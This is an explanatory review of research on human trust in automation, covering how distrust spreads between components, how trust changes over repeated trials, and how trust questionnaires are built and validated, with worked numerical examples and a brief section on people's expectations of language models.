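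Most of the interesting cases lie between component-specific and system-wide trust. Suppose a fault lowers a person's trust in the faulty aid by 40 points and her trust in a sound one by 10. The spread is the second drop divided by the first, or 0.25. It would be 0 if her trust were perfectly specific and 1 if she treated the two aids as one. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, count any spread as system-wide trust, so the label covers a spread of 0.1 as well as one of 0.9. The label also depends on the size of the experiment. Ten participants might show no significant spread where a hundred would, so a researcher could report component-specific trust in the smaller experiment and system-wide trust in the larger one even though people behaved identically in both.

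Trust may also drift over time, as in experiments with a single aid, so the best comparison is with people whose aids all keep working.

### The milk plant

The earliest experiments of this kind used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurizes milk. A pump drives raw milk through heaters to a three-way valve. The valve releases milk at the right temperature as product, sends milk that is too cool back for another pass, and diverts overheated milk to waste. The operator tries to produce as much good milk as possible.

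In Lee and Moray's experiments (1992 and 1994), the plant had three subsystems, and operators could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. One subsystem occasionally failed to carry out an action while the other two worked perfectly. Operators rated their trust in each subsystem. Their trust was component-specific, because it could change for one subsystem without changing for the others. Lee and Moray also used the ratings to model how trust changes from trial to trial.

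Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, reported two experiments with a similar plant. Distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component in the same plant or to other systems. The two functions might be, for example, a pump's control of the milk flow and its display of the flow rate, either of which can be wrong while the other is right.

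Lee and See, who mention only that distrust did not spread between independent controllers, leave out the spread within a component. The plant operators had high functional specificity between components and lower specificity within them. Lee and See's own model allows for this, because it distinguishes several levels of detail at which people can have information about automation: the system, its functions, their sub-functions and their modes. They suggest that highly specific trust may require specific information at each level. An operator who knows that the pump and the heater are separate machines may know much less about how the pump's flow control and its display are connected. (Modes are harder still, and pilots' confusion about them has contributed to accidents.)

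The spread of distrust within a component may also have been sensible, because an operator who can't believe the displayed flow rate has lost one way of checking whether the pump is running at the right speed. But Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance, so some of the distrust may have been a reaction to the errors themselves rather than to their effects.

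Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, reprogrammed the plant and repeated Muir and Moray's experiment, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students. The students rated the pump's control and display separately as well as the pump as a whole. Whether a failure occurred, and of what type, had relatively small effects on trust. This makes the replication a weak test of specificity, because if a fault hardly lowers trust in the faulty part, there is little distrust that could spread to other parts.

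### Two, four and eight gauges

Later experiments with aviation tasks gave the opposite result. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, asked 36 people to monitor two gauges while tracking a moving target, as if they were flying a drone. Each gauge had its own aid, which reported whether something was wrong, and the two aids differed in reliability. They concluded that participants combined their experience of both aids into a single estimate for the whole system instead of judging each aid independently.

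With two gauges, the faulty aid is half of the system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes two experiments in which it was a smaller part. Rice and Geels (2010) used four gauges, dropped the tracking task and had the faulty aid miss failures instead of raising false alarms. In *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013), Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight gauges, with one aid either 100% or 70% reliable. Both teams again found system-wide trust.

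These researchers inferred trust mainly from what people did. According to Lopez and colleagues, people who have an unreliable aid can respond more slowly with the sound aids, check them more often and perform worse with them. Slower responses are ambiguous, because watching one gauge closely leaves a person less attention for the others, even if she trusts their aids. More checking and less agreement with a sound aid are better evidence of lower trust. A busy person who still trusted that aid would probably check it less.

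If people combine all the aids into one estimate, the effect on each sound aid should shrink as the number of aids grows. Suppose one aid is 70% reliable and the rest are perfect. With two aids, the average reliability is 85%, so someone who trusted every aid at the average would undertrust the sound one by 15 points and overtrust the faulty one by 15. With four aids, the average is 92.5%, and they would undertrust each sound aid by 7.5 points and overtrust the faulty one by 22.5. With eight, the average is 96.25%, and the errors are 3.75 and 26.25 points. So with many aids, treating them as one system does little harm to the use of the sound ones, and the danger is overtrust in the faulty one. The loss of trust still spread detectably to the sound gauges when there were eight, which may mean that people lower their trust in sound aids by more than averaging would. But the eight-gauge experiment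 also had a larger sample, which makes small effects easier to detect. Lopez and colleagues describe the usual pattern as a smaller loss of trust in the sound aids than in the faulty one, which doesn't fit a single estimate for the whole system.

The kind of error also matters. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) appears to describe the same eight-gauge experiment. It distinguishes compliance (acting when an aid reports a problem) from reliance in a narrow sense (not acting when the aid reports none). False alarms and misses both affected how people used the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect on both measures. This may be because a false alarm makes people stop to check a gauge that is fine, whereas they may never notice a miss.

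### Distrust of devices nobody has tried

Rice and colleagues tested whether distrust also spreads to devices about which people have no information. They asked 94 Americans to imagine either an uneventful flight or one on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Participants then rated their trust in the automation behind the masks, autopilot, flaps, landing gear and seat video monitor from −3 (extreme distrust) to +3 (extreme trust). In a second survey, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and for some of them the low-fuel warning came on although the tank was almost full. In both surveys, people who read about a failure gave lower ratings to the other devices too. The effect of the failure differed between devices, so people did not treat the aircraft or the car as a single unit.

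Rice and colleagues take this as evidence that system-wide trust is robust. But the participants had no experience of the autopilot or the brakes, and the failure was almost the only specific thing they knew about the vehicle. A faulty warning light in a rental car could mean that the company neglects its maintenance, so it is reasonable to trust the brakes less. The survey can't show whether this lower trust would last through an hour of driving with working brakes.

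They also looked for the kind of person most prone to system-wide trust. Age, gender, income and education did not predict it, but negative feelings about automation failures did, and explained about a fifth of the variation in both surveys. They measured each person's loss of trust by comparing her rating with the average rating in the group that read about no failure. Because everyone's rating was compared with the same average, the measure ranks people by how little they trusted the devices after the failure. People who dislike automation failures may have trusted the devices less all along, so the result does not show that they lost more trust.

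### Why the plant and the gauges differ

Plant operators might tell their controllers apart because a pump looks and behaves differently from a heater, whereas a row of gauges looks like one instrument. Kluck and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of appearance with four simulated drones. Half of the participants saw drones that looked alike, and the others saw drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size. Lopez and colleagues report that distrust spread from one drone to the others in both groups. Participants in the second group could surely see the differences, but may still have thought of the drones as four examples of the same thing.

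Another difference could be how much people learn about each aid. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) gave participants feedback on every component's performance. People then trusted the components to different degrees, but one unreliable component still lowered their trust in the reliable ones. Rice and Geels also varied information and feedback, both of which improved people's performance, but system-wide trust persisted in almost every condition.

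Workload might matter because a busy person has no time to keep track of each aid's reliability separately. Keller and Rice's participants tracked a target while watching the gauges, but Rice and Geels found the same pattern without the tracking task, so a second task isn't necessary for distrust to spread. Lopez and colleagues suggest a broader version of this explanation. Time pressure or a hard task often left people in the aviation experiments little choice about how to use the aids, and people with more freedom may be able to judge each aid on its merits.

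Experience is the explanation with the least evidence for or against it. Most of these experiments last less than an hour. Lopez and colleagues count only three that lasted several days: Lee and Moray's two, and one by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000). All three found component-specific trust, but all three also used a simulated pasteurization plant, so the cause could be the long exposure or something about the plant. Nobody had separated the two when Lopez and colleagues wrote. An experimenter could do so by having people watch gauges for a week or run the plant for only an hour.

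People may also have different beliefs about why the aids fail. A pump and a heater have different mechanisms, so a fault in one is weak evidence of a fault in the other. Eight aids that do the same job on eight gauges could easily run the same software, so a fault in one could suggest faults in the rest. The researchers knew that only one aid was faulty, but the participants had to work this out. Researchers could test this explanation directly by telling one group that a single company made all the aids and another group that eight companies did.

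### One voice or four

Lopez and colleagues tried to make aids distinct by giving them different voices. 82 students used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. They could move a slider for each room or delegate the job to a voice assistant. Half of the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the others had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The automation worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials. For the next 48 trials, the living room's automation worked only 60% of the time. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 at the end of each block. The table gives the average ratings and the share of trials on which students delegated the job.

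| Assistants | Room | Trust, before → after | Share delegated, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voice | Living room (faulty) | 47 → 21 | 35% → 28% |
| One voice | Other three rooms | 46 → 65 | 34% → 51% |
| Four voices | Living room (faulty) | 45 → 24 | 35% → 22% |
| Four voices | Other three rooms | 45 → 42 | 36% → 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only in the living room, while with one voice it fell there and rose in the other three rooms. Lopez and colleagues conclude that one voice promoted system-wide trust and four voices promoted component-specific trust, because only the students with one voice changed how much they trusted the rooms that had stayed the same.

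That conclusion uses "system-wide trust" loosely, because the term normally means that a fault lowers trust in everything. At the end, the students who heard one voice trusted the rooms that always worked 44 points more than the living room, compared with 18 points for the students who heard four voices. The true difference in reliability was 40 points. A rating of trust is not an estimate of reliability, so 44 isn't necessarily more accurate than 18, but by these figures the single voice didn't make the students worse at distinguishing the rooms and may have helped them. The increase in trust in the other rooms was also in the right direction, because those rooms never failed.

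Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the students with one voice may have become better calibrated. They prefer their own interpretation because trust in a room changed while its reliability stayed constant and another room's reliability fell. But trust in a constant room can also change while people are still learning how reliable it is. Students delegated each room's lights on only about 4 of the first 12 trials, and the assistant reported results only for jobs they delegated, so their first ratings rested on very little evidence. Over the next 48 trials, the students with one voice delegated the lights in each room that stayed reliable about 24 times, and those with four voices about 17 times. Lopez and colleagues say that similar use rules out a difference in exposure. The difference in use was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show it was zero. No group had four perfect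 rooms throughout, so nobody can tell how much trust would have grown without a fault.

The rise may still be real. Lopez and colleagues cite an experiment by Ross (2008) in which people found a reliable component more trustworthy once it was paired with an unreliable one. A good aid may look better next to a bad one, which is the opposite of the spread in the gauge experiments. If so, average trust across the aids could stay the same while people discriminated between them better. In the single-voice group, average trust over the four rooms rose from 46 to 54, even though one room had become much worse.

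### When pooling is reasonable

Perfect specificity isn't always best, because evidence about one function can be evidence about another. In all these experiments, a fall in trust in a sound aid counts as a failure of discrimination, which is often but not always correct.

The clearest case is a shared cause of failure. Suppose a car's lane-keeping and its speed-sign reader use the same camera, which is misaligned in one car in ten. Each function works 95% of the time with an aligned camera and 55% of the time with a misaligned one. Apart from the camera, their failures are unrelated. A driver who has not yet seen either function in use should expect the sign reader to work 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 55% = 91% of the time.

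Suppose the lane-keeping fails the first two times she uses it. The probability of two failures in a row is 0.45² = 0.2025 with a misaligned camera and 0.05² = 0.0025 with a good one. Good cameras are nine times as common, so the weighted probabilities are 0.1 × 0.2025 = 0.02025 and 0.9 × 0.0025 = 0.00225, which makes the odds 9 to 1 that the camera is misaligned. She should therefore expect the sign reader to work only 0.9 × 55% + 0.1 × 95% = 59% of the time, although she has never seen it fail. Her trust in the lane-keeping should fall by the same 32 points, so the correct spread is 1. If her cruise control uses radar and shares nothing with the camera, her trust in it should not change.

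Good performance by one function can also justify more trust in the other. If the sign reader then gets ten signs right in a row, the chance that the camera is misaligned drops to about 4%, and she should trust both functions at about 94%. A driver who judged each function only by its own record would learn nothing about the lane-keeping from those ten signs.

Pooling can also be reasonable when functions share no cause but the person has seen little of each. Suppose that a company's aids have success rates that vary around an average of 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Someone who has watched one of them *n* times should combine its own record with the company average:

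estimate = *w* × (the aid's own success rate) + (1 − *w*) × 80%, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + 15)

The 15 is the average variance of a single outcome (0.8 × 0.2 − 0.1² = 0.15) divided by the variance between aids (0.1² = 0.01). After five cases, *w* is 0.25. If the aid has succeeded in three of the five, or 60%, the best estimate is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 80% = 75%. After 60 cases with the same 60% success rate, *w* is 0.8 and the best estimate is 64%.

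With five cases, a person who judges each aid only by its own record will typically be wrong by about 17 percentage points. One who ignores the differences and trusts every aid at 80% will typically be wrong by 10 points, and one who combines the two by about 9. A person with no functional specificity therefore does much better than one who judges each aid separately. After 60 cases, the aid's own record is a better guide than the average, with typical errors of 5 points for the record, 10 for the average and about 4.5 for the combination. People seldom know the average in advance. When they don't, a failure in one aid also lowers the best estimate of the average, and therefore of the other aids' reliability.

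By this standard, the distrust shown by Muir and Moray's operators was fairly reasonable. It spread within a component, where a common cause is likely, but not to an independent component. The respondents in Rice and colleagues' surveys had no observations of the other devices, so they had to generalize from the information they had. It is harder to defend people who keep doubting a sound aid after seeing feedback on its many successes.

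Lopez and colleagues point out that designers may sometimes want system-wide trust. If a plant needs all of its subsystems to run safely, the operator should stop using all of them when one becomes unreliable. But this argument concerns reliance rather than trust, since the operator can shut down a working heater because the pump has failed and still trust the heater completely.

### From one question to another

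The same language model may translate a letter, solve an equation and summarize a contract, and people have to decide for themselves which of these tasks count as separate functions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how seeing a model get one question right or wrong changes people's expectations about another. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks. People generalized consistently enough that a computer model could predict their judgements.

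Vafa and colleagues then examined how well language models would perform on the questions people would choose to ask them. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4, which is now several generations old, could do worse than a less capable one. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user consults a model only when she is almost certain that it will be right. A weak model makes visible mistakes, so she uses it for only 100 easy questions and gets 2 wrong answers. She then sees a stronger model solve a hard problem and concludes that it can do anything easier. She uses it for 1,000 questions and gets 80 wrong answers, because some tasks that are easy for her are hard for the model. The stronger model is better on any given question, but its error rate on the questions she chooses is 8% instead of 2%.

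This user pools evidence across tasks, which is reasonable because a single model produces all the answers. Her mistake is to group the tasks as she would for a person. A human student who can solve differential equations can almost certainly multiply two long numbers, so success at one is strong evidence about the other. For a model, the connection may be weaker. Telling her to judge each task separately would leave her with almost no evidence about tasks she had not tried. Examples showing which of the model's abilities tend to fail together would help her more.

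## Trust measured repeatedly over time

Suppose two people both rate their trust in an aid at 70 out of 100 at the end of a session. The first person's trust fell from 90 when the aid got worse halfway through. The second person didn't notice the change, and their trust stayed at 70 throughout. Only the first person showed temporal specificity, which concerns how trust changes when capability changes, but the final ratings can't reveal this difference. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* describes such a rating as a snapshot and notes that most earlier researchers relied on one.

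With repeated ratings, a researcher can see how soon trust responds to a change, how far it moves and whether it comes back. The ratings have to be frequent enough, because someone who asks every 50 trials can miss a dip that lasts only ten trials.

### Inertia and the time constant

Lee and Moray asked participants about their trust after every trial. In their first experiment with the milk plant, participants ran the plant for 60 trials over three days, and a pump developed faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Lee reports in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), that the effects of faults were spread over several trials.

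The researchers used a time-series model to predict each rating from the person's trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Trust has inertia in this model because each rating depends partly on the one before. Lee and See describe trust as a first-order process, in which a fault has its largest effect at once and the effect then fades exponentially.

A simple rule of this kind is:

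new trust = old trust + α × (outcome − old trust)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. On each trial, trust moves a fraction α, between 0 and 1, of the way from its current value to the outcome. If α is 0.2 and a person's trust is 0.9, an error by the aid lowers it to 0.72 and a correct answer raises it to 0.92.

Suppose that an aid has been right 90% of the time for so long that her trust averages 0.9, and its capability then falls to 0.5. Her expected trust after *n* more trials is:

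0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − α)ⁿ

After five trials, expected trust is about 0.63 for a person with an α of 0.2 and about 0.81 for a person with an α of 0.05. It comes within 0.1 of the new capability after about 6 trials for the first person and about 27 for the second.

The time constant is how long trust takes to close 63% of the gap, about 4.5 trials for the first person and 19.5 for the second. Lee and See use it to measure temporal specificity, so a short time constant means high specificity.

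Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, report Moray's explanation that the original model goes back only one trial because adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Older outcomes still affect trust, because operators' trust on the previous trial already reflects what they learned before it. If α is 0.05, an outcome from ten trials ago still has about 60% as much weight as the latest one.

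### How much of reliance the models explain

Lee and See report that a time-series equation accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. According to Lee, the figures (60.9% to 86.5% for the use of three automatic controllers) come from a model that combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control, so they do not measure the influence of trust alone.

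Gao and Lee (2006) point out in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* that previous use of the controller also helped to predict its present use. People who have chosen a setting tend to leave it alone. If an operator runs a pump automatically for 50 trials and by hand for the next 50, someone who always guesses that she will repeat her last choice will be wrong only once, whatever made her switch. The high percentages therefore show that reliance has inertia, but not how much of that reliance trust explains.

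Gao and Lee built a simulation that separates some of these influences. The simulated operator's belief about the automation moves towards the capability she observes. At each step, her trust moves halfway towards that belief, a rate that Gao and Lee took from Lee and Moray's work. She switches between automatic and manual control only when the difference between her trust and her self-confidence passes a threshold.

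They compared the simulation with data from 24 people who had run a simulated juice plant. The simulation accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how people divided their time between automatic and manual control. In the best-fitting condition, however, removing the inertia of trust, so that it matched belief at each step, reduced the figure only from 79% to 77%, perhaps because belief lags too. These data therefore provide little information about the time constant of trust itself.

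Removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6%, because real operators usually stayed in one mode for a whole trial. An operator's trust can decline gradually over many trials while her reliance changes all at once. Recording only when the operator switches modes shows when her trust fell below her self-confidence, but not how fast it was falling.

The juice plant results also suggest that the time constant isn't a fixed trait of a person. Trust had less inertia among operators who heard sounds that changed with the state of the plant than among those who heard unrelated noise. Slow adjustment can therefore mean that people have trouble seeing what the automation is doing, which a designer can change.

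### Acute and chronic faults

How trust should respond to a fault depends on how long the fault will last. Lee and See distinguish acute failures from chronic ones. After an acute failure, such as a broken part that somebody replaces, the automation returns to its earlier capability. A chronic failure, such as a software bug that nobody fixes, is permanent. Trust falls after an acute failure and then recovers. During a chronic failure, it falls until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

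Trust can reasonably recover during a chronic failure, even though the automation has not improved, because trust concerns whether the automation will help the operator reach her goals. If she knows that a pump always runs 10% too slowly, she can set it 11% higher and get the flow she wants.

Two driving-simulator experiments tracked trust before, during and after such events. In the first, 31 people played Tetris in a car that drove itself along a motorway, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each of seven overtaking manoeuvres. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway and stopped at the roadside. Their average trust fell from 5.7 to 5.1, then returned to 5.7 after the next manoeuvre. Trust also dipped by 0.1 in the other group, so the malfunction accounts for a drop of about 0.5. After the seventh manoeuvre, the groups did not differ significantly, so measuring trust only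 at that point would have missed the malfunction's effect.

The car also asked everyone to take over the driving twice. Across both groups, trust dipped from 5.5 to 5.3 at the first take-over and then returned to 5.5. At the second, near the end of the drive, it fell from 5.9 to 5.5, and then to 5.3 on the final questionnaire. Both falls are difficult to judge because a car that hands over control has reached a limit but has also correctly detected it. A driver might reasonably trust it less on the stretch ahead and just as much on the ordinary motorway, and a single rating of the car doesn't distinguish between these situations.

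In the second experiment, with 47 people, the researchers told some participants beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces could confuse the car's sensors, and let them practise with a malfunction. When a malfunction came during the main drive, their trust fell from 5.8 to 5.7 and then returned to 5.8. Among participants without this preparation, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 and then returned to about 5.6. Only the unprepared group's drop was statistically significant, but the two groups had 12 and 11 people, so the difference between the drops is uncertain. The preparation did not significantly reduce trust at the start.

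If the difference is real, the prepared drivers' trust was steadier because they already knew most of what they could learn from the malfunction. A measure of temporal specificity based on how quickly trust adjusts would give them a lower score than the unprepared drivers, even though the prepared drivers understood the car better.

### Slower recovery than decline

A dynamic view of trust also allows for hysteresis, which Lee and See define as a delayed response that depends on the direction of the change. Ordinary inertia delays falls and rises in trust equally, whereas hysteresis delays one more than the other. If a person's α is 0.2 when capability has fallen and 0.05 when it has risen, her expected trust will have closed 67% of the gap five trials after a fall, but only 23% five trials after an equal rise. If capability keeps going up and down, her trust will be too low on average.

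Some evidence suggests that early experience with automation continues to affect trust after its reliability changes. Lee and See cite an experiment in which trust was more resilient when reliability started high and declined than when it started low and increased. In Rittenberg and colleagues' colour task, trust kept falling while an aid improved from chance to perfect performance.

However, recovery may be slow because operators who have switched to manual control don't see the automation improve, rather than because of how they learn. Gao and Lee simulated two groups of operators with the same learning rule. One group could always see how well the automation was working, while the other could see this only when using it. The groups behaved identically until the automation recovered from a fault. By then many operators had switched to manual control, and those who could see the recovery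 went back to the automation sooner.

Gao and Lee suggest this may explain why trust in Lee and Moray's pump never fully recovered, while participants in other studies returned to automation as soon as it recovered. To find hysteresis in the person, a researcher has to make the aid's performance equally visible before and after the change. The colour task comes closer to this because participants saw every recommendation, but most versions didn't tell them which ones were right.

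### What one success or failure does to trust

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* looks at these adjustments one outcome at a time. Seventy-five people studied 150 pictures and then completed 40 recognition trials. On each trial, they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, received an aid's recommendation and made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was right, then rated their trust in the aid on a slider from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the participant. The table shows the average change in trust after each common combination of events.

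| Person's first choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The aid's failures changed trust two to four times as much as its successes did. Other researchers had found the same imbalance when each person experienced only one or two failures, and this study found it even in people who experienced 12 failures in 40 trials. Researchers usually interpret this as a negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than good.

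But the α rule predicts the same asymmetry without any bias. A person whose trust is 0.73 can lose up to 0.73 but gain only 0.27, so a failure lowers her trust 2.7 times as much as a success raises it. If α is 0.06, she loses 4.4 points on a 100-point scale after a failure and gains 1.6 after a success. In the table, the average loss is 4.3 and the average gain is 1.6, and participants' final trust averaged about 71. These figures therefore fit someone who weighs successes and failures equally and already trusts the aid quite highly. Lee and Moray's operators had also been gaining trust for many trials when they met their first fault.

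This argument assumes that participants used the slider as a probability scale, which they may not have done. It also predicts that people who trust an aid more will lose more trust when it fails, but the size of the adjustments did not differ significantly between the three levels of reliability. Final trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. These averages are close to the levels of about 61, 73 and 86 at which a person would settle if their α were 1.5 times as large after failures as after successes, so a mild bias is possible. A better test would compare adjustments after failures and successes when trust is near 50, because trust can then move equally far in either direction.

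Changes in trust also depended on the participant's own performance. An error by the aid lowered trust by 5.0 points when the participant had abandoned a right answer to follow it, but by only 3.7 when she had kept her answer. The study attributes this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. The aid made the same mistake in both cases, so its capability can't justify the difference.

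Participants also gave the aid more credit for a correct recommendation when their own first choice had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2). The study counts this as a bias too, but it could be sensible. A picture that a participant gets right without help is probably easy, so the aid's success on it is weak evidence of skill. This reasoning fails only if the pictures that are easy for the participant are no easier for the aid.

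Less reliable aids ended up with lower trust because participants met more failures, not because they reacted more strongly to each one. No participant's aid changed during the session, so much of the movement in trust after the first few trials was a response to luck. Some of it was still useful, because participants were learning how good the aid was. A person who averaged all the outcomes so far would close 1/*n* of the gap between her current trust and the *n*th outcome, so her adjustments would shrink from half of the gap on the second trial to a fortieth on the last. Over the session they would average about 8% of the gap, which is close to the 6% that fits the table. Researchers would have to compare early adjustments with late ones to find out whether people's adjustments shrink in this way or remain the same fraction of the gap.

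### The cost of following every change

Lee and See argue that trust is more likely to match the automation's current capability when temporal specificity is higher. But if high temporal specificity means a short time constant, then under the α rule a person whose trust quickly follows changes in capability will also follow chance runs of success and failure, because people see only outcomes and not capability itself.

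Suppose an aid's capability stays at 0.8. A person's trust will average 0.8 in the long run whatever her α, but it will vary around that average with a standard deviation of:

√[α/(2 − α) × 0.8 × 0.2]

This is about 0.13 if α is 0.2 and about 0.06 if α is 0.05. The person who needs only 6 trials to catch up with a real decline also has about twice as much meaningless variation in her trust.

That variation can change what she does. Suppose she is right 70% of the time without the aid and follows it only when she trusts it more than herself. If α is 0.2, one error lowers her trust from 0.8 to 0.64, and she stops following an aid that is still better than she is. If α is 0.05, her trust falls below 0.7 only after three errors in a row.

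Which person does better depends on how often capability changes. In the table, capability alternates between 0.9 and 0.5 at regular intervals. The table gives the typical error in trust before each trial (the square root of the average squared difference between trust and capability). The second-to-last column is for a person whose trust stays at 0.7, and the last is for one who recognises the two conditions and learns about each separately, with an α of 0.05.

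| Trials between changes | α = 0.2 | α = 0.05 | Constant trust of 0.7 | Separate trust for each condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

When capability changes every 10 trials, both people who follow outcomes do worse than the one who ignores them, because the next change is near by the time they notice the last one. Fast adjustment has a small advantage when changes come every 50 trials. When they come every 200, the slower person does better because conditions are mostly stable, and quick reactions then only add noise.

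The person in the last column does best at every interval. She chooses between her two estimates based on the situation, so she doesn't need to react strongly to each outcome. The driver who lowers her trust in the lane-keeping when she turns on the wipers does the same.

Lee and See's preference for high temporal specificity is therefore sound if it means that trust should follow capability, including changes in capability that the situation causes. It doesn't justify shortening the time constant as a general rule, because a short one helps only when changes are large, last for a while and come without warning. When people can learn what causes the changes, teaching them the cause is better than teaching them to react faster.

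### AI advisers and updates

People learn how capable an AI adviser is from repeated use only if they find out when it was right, which participants in Ventura and colleagues' melanoma experiment never did. Even immediate feedback may not be enough, as Holland and Neyedli found with the colour task.

An update to the model behind an adviser creates a different problem, because it can change the adviser's capability overnight and permanently. Suppose an update lowers an adviser's accuracy from 90% to 50% on the questions a person asks. If nobody tells her, she has to notice the change from the adviser's mistakes. After 20 cases, the typical error in her trust is about 0.17 if α is 0.2, nearly all of it noise, and 0.16 if α is 0.05, most of it lag.

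If she knows when the update happened, she can set aside the old record and average only the outcomes since then. Her typical error after 20 cases is then 0.11. She learns quickly at first, when each outcome is a large part of her evidence, and more slowly later. An announcement therefore lets her adjust her learning rate over time, which no single value of α allows. But discarding the whole record would be a mistake if the update left most of the adviser's abilities unchanged. A provider could help by saying which tasks the update affected.

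### A lag that disappears in the average

Repeated ratings lose much of their value if researchers average them over the session. Suppose that capability alternates between 0.9 and 0.5 every 20 trials, and that α is 0.05. Once the pattern has settled, the person's expected trust climbs from 0.61 to 0.79 while the aid is good and falls back to 0.61 while it is bad. Trust is therefore 0.29 too high just as the aid gets worse and 0.29 too low just as it improves. Yet trust averages 0.70 over the session, the same as capability.

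On each trial, expected trust changes by α times the difference between capability and trust. Over a full cycle, expected trust returns to its starting value, so these changes add up to zero. The differences must then also add up to zero, however small α is. Mean bias is therefore zero whether a person adjusts within five trials or takes a hundred.

Separate averages for good and bad periods show that something is wrong but can suggest the wrong cause. This person's trust averages 0.71 in the good periods and 0.69 in the bad ones, a trust slope of about 0.06. On these averages, she appears to have almost no resolution, as if she had barely noticed a difference of 40 percentage points. Her trial-by-trial ratings show that she responds to every change, but too late for her response to be useful. With an α of 0.2, the averages would be 0.80 and 0.60, and the slope about 0.5.

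The errors cancel only because capability rises as often as it falls. Suppose instead that the aid is right 90% of the time for 50 trials and 50% of the time for the next 50. If a person's trust starts at 0.9 and her α is 0.05, her average trust will be about 0.07 above the aid's average capability. If the aid improves from 50% to 90% and her trust starts at 0.5, her average trust will be 0.07 too low. A researcher who saw only these averages would diagnose overtrust in the first case and undertrust in the second, although the person learns the same way in both.

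## Questionnaires and surveys of research practice

Trust is easy to compare with capability when people state their trust as a percentage, but most researchers ask for something else, such as how strongly people agree that they are confident in a system. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn et al., 2021) identified 30 separate trust scales and found that researchers most often wrote their own questions, many of them single items. The wording of the questions limits which of the four properties the answers can reveal, and the units of the answers determine whether they can show that a person trusts an aid too much.

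### What the common scales cover

The most widely used questionnaire is the Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive" and "The system is reliable", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers usually reverse the scores of the negative statements and average all 12.

The statements are about the system as a whole, which can hide differences between situations. A driver who trusts her lane-keeping system on dry roads but not in the rain might agree both that she is confident in the system and that she is wary of it. Her average score would fall near the middle of the scale, as would that of a driver with moderate trust in all weather.

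Expert reviewers for an online database of human-robot interaction scales criticised how Jian and colleagues developed the scale. Jian and colleagues had tested single words, then turned them into statements without reporting how, and it is unclear whether they tested the statements. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) supplied some of the missing tests. In the first of its four studies, 270 people each read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Good performance raised trust by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about good performance would give a higher rating than one who read about bad performance about 87% to 91% of the time.

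The scale therefore detects large differences in performance. But each person rated only one system, so the study doesn't measure any individual's resolution or show whether any rating was too high.

McGrath and colleagues also produced a three-item version of their scale, in which people rate how confident they are in the AI assistant, how reliable it is and how much they can trust it. In two further studies with 362 people, it performed about as well as the full scale. It is short enough to repeat during a task, whereas researchers usually give the full scale only at the end of a block.

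They chose the three items partly because people's answers to them agreed closely with their answers to the rest of the scale. The short version's internal consistency was 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between the items. High consistency is desirable in a measure of one general attitude, but selecting items for it works against specificity. Suppose a questionnaire had one statement about dry roads and another about rain. If some drivers distinguished between the two and others did not, the answers would agree less closely, and a researcher who wanted consistency might drop one.

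Chancey and colleagues (2017) started from Lee and See's theory instead. They adapted an older questionnaire so that separate groups of items cover an aid's performance, process and purpose. The three groups concern different reasons for trusting the same aid, not different functions of it, so they do not measure functional specificity.

Karpinsky and colleagues (2018) used this questionnaire with students who monitored gauges in a flight simulation using an aid that was 70% reliable. When a second task got harder, the students rated the aid's performance and process lower, although the aid was as reliable as before. A researcher who made an aid worse and the work harder at the same time could mistake this effect for good resolution.

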